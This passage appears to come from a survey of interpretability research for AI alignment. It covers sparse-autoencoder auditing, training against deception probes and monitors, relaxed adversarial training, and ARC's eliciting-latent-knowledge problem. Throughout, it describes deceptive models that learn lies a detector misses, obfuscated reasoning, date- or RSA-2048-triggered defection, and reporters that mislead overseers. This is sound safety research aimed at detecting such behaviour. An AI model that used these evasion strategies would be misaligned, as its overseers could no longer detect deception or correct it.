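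*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether a complete list of features would describe a model, even in principle. There is good evidence that models represent many things as directions, but enumeration works only if everything a model computes consists of directions that people can label one by one. A variable that counts how often a program has repeated a step corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so examples of text would not reveal its meaning. A chess program may know how a knight moves without any feature that stands for the rule, because the knowledge is spread over many circuits and rules of thumb. If a model's tendency to deceive were spread out in the same way, an auditor could label every feature correctly and still miss it.

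### The results of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether the dictionaries were good enough to be useful. Classifiers had to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that were unlike those in their training data. A classifier built on a few of a dictionary's concepts might be expected to generalise well if the model really uses those concepts. That classifier did worse than an ordinary linear probe, and the team deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that, in a separate study, classifiers built on sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions. It also suggests that a dictionary's error in rebuilding states may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

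Marks, whose team at Anthropic had built the auditing game with a hidden objective, objected that such experiments do not test whether a dictionary is complete, since even a perfect dictionary might not make a classifier generalise better. He has a point, because a linear probe gets labelled examples of the concept it must detect, while a sparse autoencoder has to find concepts without labels. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had based its decision on several failed applications and on defects in the dictionaries, including missing features and entries that often failed to fire. Those defects are more direct evidence about whether a dictionary can list every feature than the classifier's score is.

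Marks agreed that people who had seen sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", the plan to list and check every feature, probably had "a big update to make". He had never relied on that plan himself. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody had anticipated.

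The dictionaries still help with this kind of discovery. After Claude 3 Sonnet told a user that it had forgotten a word, Templeton and colleagues found an active entry for internal conflict, which they might not have thought to look for. When they strengthened it, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. In *AuditBench*, entries about regulation likewise led an automated auditor to a hidden bias, and neither discovery required a complete list.

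By October 2026 researchers had designed dictionaries that organise their entries in nested levels or in families of parents and children. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey from that month, points out that a search for a feature may fail because of the part of the model examined, the dictionary's constraints, its training data or the encoder. An auditor has to rule out all of these before concluding that a dangerous feature does not exist. Researchers can check a dictionary against the true features only on artificial data, where they chose the features themselves.

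Another paper from the same month, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". It cites *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If two training runs produce different lists of features for the same model, at least one is not the complete list the argument requires.

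## Using interpretability during training

An interpretability tool with gaps can't certify that a model is safe, but it may still show that training is going wrong in time for developers to act. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* contains four versions of this idea, which add to the training process either people's judgements of a model's reasons, an overseer's inspection of each new version of the model, the tool's output itself, or a decision to stop.

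### What enters the training process

Developers commonly train models on human feedback, in which raters judge a model's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. Raters can't correct faults they don't see. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan et al., 2018), an article on visual interfaces for inspecting image classifiers, described two ways this can happen. A bias may be too slight to show in any single output. Or the model may make decisions in a way that causes harm only in situations not used for training. The article proposed showing raters how the model reached its decision and letting them judge that too. Suppose a model ranks job applications and slightly favours men. Each ranking might look reasonable, but a rater who could see that a feature for the applicant's sex had raised a score could mark the decision down.

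Reading a network's algorithm and then adjusting it through feedback could take a great many corrections. Wei Dai, commenting on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, worried that this amounts to "programming by nudging" and wondered whether Olah was assuming that future models would learn from far fewer examples.

Informed oversight applies process feedback to schemes that build stronger models from weaker ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one such scheme, imitative amplification. A person answers questions with help from a model M, for instance by breaking a hard question into easier ones and asking M those. The person and the model together are called Amp(M). Developers train M to imitate the answers of Amp(M), the person starts working with the improved M, and the cycle repeats. Whenever the target of imitation changes, Amp(M) also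 uses transparency tools to check M for deception or anything else that could be catastrophic.

This approach is attractive because the overseer improves along with the model. The overseer is always at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate, although the model can become stronger than what it imitates by finding a more compact way to do the same thing. Hubinger added that even a stronger overseer could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find. He suggested checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as myopia, where a model chooses its output by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences.

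A tool in the loss function needs no person to interpret what it finds. Training minimises a combined score:

L = L_task + λ·L_tool

L_task measures how badly the model does its job. L_tool measures how strongly the tool detects something developers want to avoid, such as a probe's score for deception. λ sets how much performance developers will give up to lower L_tool, and λ = 0 is ordinary training. Gradient descent can reduce both terms in the same way if the tool is differentiable, which means engineers can calculate how a small change to any weight would change L_tool. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* noted that essentially all of its techniques have this property.

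To see what the extra term can achieve, suppose that deceiving the raters earns a better task score than honesty, and that training could produce any of three networks.

| Network | L_task | L_tool | L when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Deceptive, and the tool can read it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Deceptive, and the tool cannot read it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Any λ above 0.4 makes the honest network score better than the readable deceiver, but no λ makes it score better than the unreadable one, whose penalty is always zero. In the ambitious version of the proposal on Nanda's list, the tool is so good that no unreadable deceiver exists. In the less ambitious version one does exist, but hiding requires extra machinery. If that machinery raised the unreadable network's task loss from 0.8 to 1.1, the honest network would score better even though the tool can be fooled.

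Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and use the tool to decide whether a run should continue. If they detect misalignment early, they can abandon the run before it has used much of its budget and try a different method or random starting point. They can also go back and redirect the run, using a procedure Hubinger proposed in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. When an inspection finds a fault, the overseer checks a version saved halfway through the preceding stretch of training, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten checks are enough to search about 1,000 saved versions. Developers then retrain from just before the fault appeared, in a way meant to prevent it. The inspections must be frequent enough that the model can't learn to deceive the overseer between them.

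Olah's team was working on a method called model diffing, which aimed to describe the difference between two models in terms of concepts instead of weights. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

### Why intervene before the model is finished

Hubinger was pessimistic about catching a model that was already deceptive, a view he restated in 2021, so he wanted a training process that selects against deception. His 2020 survey compared two ways of adding oversight to amplification. If the overseer inspects the model only occasionally, the model might become deceptive between inspections and then obscure its reasoning. If training instead penalises the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe throughout, it may constantly push the model away from deception, and a deceptive model may never form. This uses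 much more of the overseer's capacity, but developers may waste fewer training runs, because a model trained to pass inspection is more likely to pass than one that has to be transparent by luck.

Some members of Nanda's discussion group made a related argument. They accepted that a skilled deceiver might learn to fool the tool, but they thought that training would have to produce a clumsy deceiver first, which couldn't fool it. If a model stays clumsy for two inspections and each has a 95% chance of catching it, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of deceivers get through, provided that the two misses are independent.

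The argument fails if models never go through a stage of clumsy deception, or if that stage is too short for an inspection to catch it. A model could learn a great deal about people, deception and interpretability from its training text before it has any goal worth hiding, so its first attempt at deception might already be competent.

Even when clumsy deceivers are common, removing them makes skilled deceivers a larger share of those left. Suppose developers could train 100 candidate models, of which 90 are honest, 9 are clumsy deceivers and 1 is a skilled deceiver. The tool catches clumsy deceivers 95% of the time and skilled ones 10% of the time, and it never flags an honest model. The last column also assumes that training against the tool turns three of the clumsy deceivers into skilled ones before the check.

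| | Before the check | After the check | After the check, if three clumsy deceivers become skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest models | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Clumsy deceivers | 9 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Skilled deceivers | 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Deceivers as a share of all models | 10% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Skilled ones as a share of deceivers | 10% | 67% | 92% |

In the middle column, the check reduces deceivers from 10% of the models to about 1.5%. Two thirds of the remaining deceivers are skilled, but the chance of ending up with a skilled deceiver is still about 1%. Developers have lost some of the value of their tool, because a clean reading now does little to rule out the deceivers that are left, but they haven't made any model worse.

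In the last column, deceivers are less common overall, but the chance of getting a skilled one has almost quadrupled. This could do more harm than good if later safeguards would have caught the clumsy deceivers anyway. The result depends mainly on whether training only selects among the networks it would have produced without the tool or also creates new ones that the tool can't read. Stopping bad runs is closer to selection. Gradient descent on L_tool searches for any change to the weights that lowers the reading, so it is much more likely to create networks the tool can't read.

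### How optimisation can break the tool

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which proposed process feedback in 2018, also warned that optimising a model to look right in an interface "may lead to the model fooling us". It mentioned that people had discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. It also pointed out that this kind of feedback places interpretability tools in an adversarial setting. That was a serious concern because recent work had found that many methods for tracing a decision back to its causes were unreliable, even though nobody had been training models against them.

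This can happen even if the model doesn't know about the tool and isn't scheming. In the example above, gradient descent might arrive at the unreadable network simply because its total loss is lower, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. L_tool also gives the model feedback on its internals, which ordinary training does not, and this is why Nanda doubted that a tool would keep working once it was part of the training process.

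Yudkowsky put the objection in its most general form in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When developers train a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts, he argued, they partly make its thinking more aligned and partly teach it to think unaligned thoughts that the detector misses. In his words, "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The argument does not establish which effect is larger, and a developer needs to know that before deciding whether to train against an interpretability tool.

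He also doubted that success with weak models would carry over to much stronger ones. If developers recreated a takeover attempt in a toy setting and used gradient descent to train it away, he expected them to get incoherent local patches that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence thinking very different thoughts. This objection applies even if nobody has managed to fool the interpretability tool. Experiments on present models can't settle it, because it is a prediction about systems that did not exist in 2022.

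One partial remedy is to use a second tool only for the final audit, as Shah suggested. This works to the extent that the tools make different mistakes. If both rely on the same direction in the model's internal state, for instance, a model that has stopped using that direction will evade both.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger's answer was to change what the model is penalised for. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves, and training penalises the model on each one. The adversary will fail if the model misbehaves only on inputs that nobody can produce in advance. Paul Christiano, who mentored Hubinger's research, gave the example of RSA-2048, a very large published number whose factors nobody knows. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the factors. It can check them by multiplying, but an adversary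 can't supply them, and someone may well publish them after the model's release. A model trained on text from the web could use the date as a simpler signal.

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. The description, called a pseudo-input, could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", for example. An overseer then works out from the model's internals what the model would do on such an input.

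*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns this into a penalty. The overseer, again a person assisted by the model, estimates how likely the described situation is to occur after release and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The penalty is the product of these two probabilities. If the situation has a 1% chance of occurring and the model would then behave unacceptably with 90% probability, the penalty is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The adversary looks for the description with the highest penalty. "Unacceptable" excludes honest mistakes and failures to do anything useful, so that avoiding unacceptable behavior does not make the model's main task much harder.

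A plain L_tool gives a low penalty when a probe finds nothing, so a deceptive model benefits from being unreadable. The proposal improves on this because Hubinger's overseer is supposed to start out uncertain and lower its estimate only when it understands the model well enough to know that it would have noticed a problem. An opaque model would therefore receive a high penalty, and becoming harder to read would increase it.

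This moves the difficulty elsewhere, because a model must exist that performs competitively, behaves acceptably and is transparent enough to prove it, and training must be able to find that model fairly easily. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition and wrote that the approach had little chance of working without a suitable transparency method. The approach also has a circularity problem, because the overseer relies on the model it is judging. Relying on an older version that people already trust would help, as long as the new version can't outwit it.

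Relaxed adversarial training is still partly subject to Goodhart's law. In his 2020 survey, Hubinger acknowledged that a model might overfit to the overseer's signal and become obfuscated in a way that passes inspection. The risk may be larger when training directly rewards the overseer's approval rather than imitation, since the model can then gain by fooling the overseer. The scheme is best understood as a specification for an interpretability tool that would be safe to train on. Nobody had such a tool in 2019, and the methods available in 2026 are far from letting an overseer judge a whole model with confidence.

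### Experiments with imperfect detectors

Researchers have since trained models against much weaker tools to see which of Yudkowsky's two effects is larger. In one early study, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. They penalised reasoning that revealed a plan for reward hacking, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes this result and presents a separate study from FAR.AI, which used a detector that reads internal states.

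The dataset contains about 65,000 examples in which a user asks a model about background information it has been given. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. The simulated raters prefer the lie unless they know that it is a lie. Checking every answer would be expensive, so a linear probe, trained on 5% of the examples, flags suspicious answers for a more careful check. A lie that the probe misses scores 2, the truth scores 1 and a lie that it catches scores −1, and these scores determine which answer is preferred.

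With these scores, if the probe catches a fraction t of lies, the average lie scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than the truth's score of 1 when t exceeds one third. Across the settings Cundy and Gleave describe, the probe caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, so a model that lied indiscriminately would score lower than an honest one, but a model that learned which lies the probe misses and told only those would score higher than either.

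Whether the model discovered them depended on how it was trained. With GRPO, a method in which the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores, it could end up deceptive in over 85% of its answers while evading the detector. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and gives the model little chance to explore, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO also produced honest models if the probe caught enough lies, or if training included a strong enough penalty for departing from a reference model. In the second case, training maximises

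J = R − β·D_KL

where R is the reward, D_KL measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model from wandering far enough to find evasive lies.

The probe always read the internal state of the original model, not the model in training. So the trained model couldn't evade it by reorganising its own internals, and had to write lies that produced a different internal state in the original model. This setup makes the experiment a fairly mild test of the Goodhart objection. It may also explain some of the evasion, since the probe relied partly on how an answer was phrased. Probes built on sparse autoencoders generally did worse than the simple linear probe.

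A later FAR.AI study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained models against detectors of their internal states in a more realistic coding environment. According to the summary in FAR.AI's *All Publications*, dated February 2026, the models developed two kinds of evasion. Some changed their internal representations, as Nanda and Yudkowsky had predicted. Others wrote deceptive text with justifications that got past the detector. Combining a detector penalty with a strong enough KL divergence penalty suppressed both.

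*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the lie-detector experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It reported less undetected deception in larger models, although they might be expected to find lies that evade the detector more easily. When the probe caught 99% of the lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Qwen models showed a similar trend at high detection rates. A probable reason is that larger models represent honest and deceptive answers more distinctly, which makes the probe better.

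The trend is encouraging, but the remaining 14% is still high. If the trained model's lies had been like those in the data, a probe with a 99% detection rate should have missed only about 1% of them. Evidently, either training had shifted the model towards lies that are harder to detect, or the model's own wording differed enough from the data to make the probe less accurate.

High detection rates are also hard to afford outside the laboratory. Each false alarm sends an honest answer to an expensive reviewer. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on the same kind of data as the model, it could catch 90% of lies while flagging 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% of the Llama model's honest answers and between 43% and 67% of the Qwen model's. A developer could save money by making the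 probe less sensitive, but it would then catch fewer lies, and a low detection rate was one of the conditions under which models learned to evade the probe in the earlier experiments.

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, another study summarised in *All Publications*, found that penalties for departing from a reference model can fail when the reward is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang identified the same condition for Goodhart's law in general. The penalty's usefulness also depends on the reference model being honest. The Llama models in these experiments had already been trained to be honest, so staying close to their starting point helped. If the starting model were deceptively aligned, a strong penalty would help to preserve its deception.

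## The eliciting latent knowledge problem and penalties that read a model's internals

The lie-detector experiments depended on examples with known answers. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is hardest where nobody can supply such examples, because only the model has information about what happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. They wanted a training method that would make a model report its latent knowledge no matter how it reasons internally. Five of the strategies they examined apply automatic penalties based on the model's internals, which nobody has to interpret.

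### The SmartVault and its reporter

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI does. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

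More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool every sensor, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

But the predictor should already have the missing information. If a robber tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and they can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases they can't follow.

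Two very different reporters would get every training question right. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator searches the points for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone, and reports that.

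In the training cases, people's conclusions are correct, so both reporters give the same answers. When tampering leaves no sign that a person would notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. Unlike a deceptively aligned model, the simulator can mislead people without having a goal of its own.

If people make systematic mistakes in labelling the training cases, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, expecting that a method that favoured the translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a few wrong ones.

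Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this argument. They defined an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, then, under fairly general conditions, every model that earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator, because honesty and simulation earn the same reward. The title is stronger than this last result, which covers only training methods that don't favor one equally successful model over another, and doesn't show how likely they are to produce a simulator. The result would not apply to a method built to favor honest models, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback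 based on interpretability as a direction for future work.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues approached the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter. If that argument fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

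A counterexample has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to be likely. No real network reasons purely with a Bayes net, but some network might reason that way about part of the world, and a worst-case strategy has to handle that possibility. The breaker also has to show a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing the right one. For example, the model might deny that someone has replaced the diamond with a fake. A dubious answer about whether an object that an AI built from scratch is really a strawberry doesn't count, because people have no clear answer to that question.

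Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Such failures could also be hard to study until the danger was close. Working on paper was also faster, since they could examine many strategies in the time it would take to run one experiment. But a counterexample shows only that a strategy can fail, so a strategy that loses the game might still work on the models that developers actually build.

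The builder begins by improving the training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could teach the operator tricks that no unaided person knows. But training a network to acquire some kinds of knowledge may take far fewer resources than explaining that knowledge to people, so the vault's AI could still have learned tricks that the assistants don't have the resources to teach.

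A more speculative option is for people to adopt whichever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, so people could use it to label little except the video itself. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. A simple case is an AI that reasons about atoms where people reason about solid objects, but Christiano and colleagues worried more about messy differences that have no neat description. ARC announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which described learning to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues' proofs don't address this difficulty because they assume that the model and its developers represent the world using the same variables.

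### Penalising a complex reporter

Better data did not separate the two reporters in the worst case, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how they work. Each of their penalties enters the training score just as an interpretability tool's reading would:

L = L_answers + λR

L_answers measures how badly the reporter answers the training questions, and R measures some property of its structure or computation. If the labels contain no errors, L_answers is the same for both reporters, so the one with the lower R has the lower total loss for any positive weight λ. The builder therefore needs to choose an R that is always lower for the direct translator.

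Penalizing complexity looks promising because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The breaker replies by making the predictor larger. This doesn't change the simulator's complexity, which depends only on the human's model, but the translator's can keep growing because it may need more and more steps to get from the predictor's variables to a human concept.

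The table illustrates this with made-up parameter counts. It assumes that the simulator needs 1 million parameters and the translator needs one parameter for every 1,000 variables in the predictor.

| Variables in the predictor | Translator's parameters | Simulator's parameters | Reporter the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million | Translator |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million | Neither |
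| 10 billion | 10 million | 1 million | Simulator |

In the bottom row, raising λ only strengthens the preference for the simulator. The builder could instead train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of its model of people. If this reduced the translator's penalty to a tenth, there would still be a crossover, but at 10 billion variables instead of 1 billion.

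Christiano and colleagues made the counterexample more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and explain these counts as objects that move, flicker or stay still. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator stores only people's rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler than the translator when the objects are large enough.

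Nobody knows where the crossover would be for a real network. Christiano and colleagues thought the messiness of real models might delay the problem. They gave the caricature of a method that works on Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters and on real models with up to a trillion. A complexity penalty could therefore work for years. Developers might not notice when it stopped working, because the reporter would still answer correctly whenever they could check.

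### Penalising computation

The simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the whole video, even to answer one question. The translator can look up something the predictor has already computed, so a penalty on running time might favour it. The predictor's size is a problem for this penalty too, because in a predictor with 10 trillion variables even a lookup could involve a great many of them. But the simulator may have to run longer on hard problems to match the translator, which can reuse the predictor's work, and the translator's advantage might grow along with the predictor.

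The breaker answers that the training questions may not be hard in a way that favors the translator. For example, an encrypted message is extremely hard to read, but it would defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones, because they couldn't rule out that a cleverly designed dataset would give the translator a lasting advantage.

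Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes its variables. The predicted video comes last, or furthest "downstream", and the simulator depends on it, while the translator can read earlier variables that represent the diamond itself. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer from the variables that represent the theft, while the simulator needs later variables that represent whether the camera will reveal it.

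The breaker's counterexample to this penalty is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. When the robber tampers with the camera, the predictor has not yet determined whether the theft will happen, but people clearly won't believe it did. A bad reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Here it stops early and answers that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, the penalty favors the reporter that uses it.

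### Comparing predictors and comparing answers

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, so many changes to the predictor would make its answers meaningless. The simulator, however, works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with.

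A simulator can get round this by memorising one predictor, so that it works with no other. Before each answer it checks part of the actual predictor against the memorised one, and it outputs nonsense if they differ. A predictor is easy to memorise if it has a short description, and even an enormous one can have a short description if it applies the same few laws to every atom it models. Christiano and colleagues didn't regard the question as completely settled. A good predictor also needs to represent how the atoms are arranged at the start, including those that make up people, and this takes a long description.

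The last penalty looks for inconsistencies in a reporter's answers across many situations. In one example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some action sequences have an innocent-looking property, X, such as reading the same part of memory repeatedly, which in fact helps to corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence a 1% chance, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand X and give each of these events a 1% chance. The reporters then describe the same situations as follows:

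| When X is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5%, as expected of unrelated events | Far less than the 6% expected of unrelated events |

The simulator uses the predictor's estimate that the diamond will look safe half the time. People find two explanations for this equally likely, that the diamond is safe and that there was tampering, so the simulator reports each in about half of those cases. It rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. Tampering and safety are therefore strongly negatively correlated in its answers, and the correlation comes from how people make inferences, not from how the vault works. A penalty on such correlations would favour the translator.

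A more sophisticated bad reporter could start from the simulator's answers, look for suspicious correlations and adjust the answers to remove them. To do this, it must know where people's expectations about the video are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal those errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, running this smaller model repeatedly would still take little compute by comparison. Christiano and colleagues called their case against this penalty "very far from watertight".

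None of the five penalties solved the problem in the worst case, but several seemed to favor the translator in the simplest cases. Christiano and colleagues had first thought the hard part was finding any loss that favors the translator. They were no longer sure whether they faced one fundamental difficulty or many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors held different views, and ARC soon offered a prize for new strategies.

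The 50% is not the chance that someone will find a solution in time, and a solution would not by itself solve alignment. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use one to build a reward that a powerful AI could safely maximise. They also expected similar penalties to help against deceptive alignment, where training again has to favour an honest policy over a deceptive one with the same loss.

### Using internals without understanding them

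These penalties use information from inside the system, but nobody has to know what the information means. A program can measure a reporter's size or running time, or record which of the predictor's variables it reads. Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, would have people find the variable for the diamond and work out how the network uses it. Unlike a penalty based on a deception probe, a penalty on complexity doesn't depend on anyone having correctly identified deception, but it does assume that the honest reporter is the simpler one.

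ELK is therefore a weaker argument for reverse engineering than its place on Nanda's list might suggest. Christiano and colleagues mention mechanistic interpretability as one way ELK might turn out to be easy in practice, but they attribute this hope to people who are generally optimistic about alignment. They planned to look for a solution that did not rely on it.

An appendix on related work examines the hope in the simplest case, where researchers find a neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room and read the answer from it. They would have to make sure, perhaps by examining its connections to other neurons, that it doesn't represent whether a person would think the diamond is there. Training a reporter would also be easy for such a model, because a penalty on complexity would favour a reporter that used the neuron.

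In the hard cases, "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals, possibly more complicated than the predictor itself. A reporter flexible enough to compute such a function can also produce the structure that interpretability researchers are looking for, even if the predictor doesn't contain it. Some truth probes had a related problem on a small scale, when they learned to track the model's answer instead of the truth.

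Researchers would then need rules for choosing between interpretations. They might check whether interpretations of different parts of the model agree, and whether an interpretation finds a concept in the model or constructs it from scratch. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that anyone who could state such rules completely could use them either to automate interpretability or to train an honest reporter. This helps explain why the tool at Hubinger's fourth level, which determines whether a model knows a given fact, would be so hard to build. Christiano and colleagues thought interpretability research and ARC's work differed mainly in method. Interpretability researchers study existing networks and try to extend their understanding as models improve, while ARC wanted something that would work for any predictor.

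People might still recognise the right interpretation once they saw it. Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe, together with the program that turns it into video. Discovering the code through science might take tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to everyday objects might take only a few, and the answer might be obvious once someone found it. This is a good reason to think human understanding could achieve more than the penalties do, but it did not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who wanted to specify how people would know that a correspondence was correct.

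They also described what they would do if someone gave them a powerful AI and very little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They reasoned that a reporter that raises an alarm people wouldn't have raised is probably not simulating people. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for sounding alarming or for being different from one another. People don't interpret the model's internals at any step of the plan. Christiano and colleagues thought it might work for ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own optimisation.

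## Interpretability in the 2022 prize proposals and what followed

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the builder's side of the game. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for any training strategy that survived every counterexample found so far, and $50,000 for one that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post from 5 January, the contest was mostly a way for ARC to find researchers it might hire. ARC suspected that better training data would not be enough, and advised entrants to "open up the black box" by adding a term to the loss that depends on the model's structure.

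The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

### What the winning proposals read from the predictor

The prizewinning ideas fall into six families, and all of them use the predictor's internals in some way.

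| Winning idea | What it takes from the predictor |
|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to a second AI | Usually its activations, which the second AI must guess from the reporter's answers |
| Require the reporter to be continuous | Pairs of internal states that are close together |
| Penalise reliance on too many parts | A record of which activations the reporter uses |
| Compress the predictor's state | A shortened version of the state |
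| Use the reporter to define interventions | The effects of editing the state and rerunning later computation |
| Train a sequence of reporters | A series of gradually more complex predictors, with a penalty on the change from one reporter to the next |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists a $20,000 prize for Sam Marks, and the results post credits him with the continuity idea. Suppose a robber puts up a screen that shows a film of the diamond. On each attempt the screen goes up faster, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, since the diamond disappears in both. The human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state has changed only a little.

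ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but reverses the meaning, so here the translator is the one whose answers change abruptly. ARC found no definition of continuity that avoided the problem. Researchers could check whether nearby states in a particular network describe similar situations, but ARC wanted a strategy that would work even if they don't.

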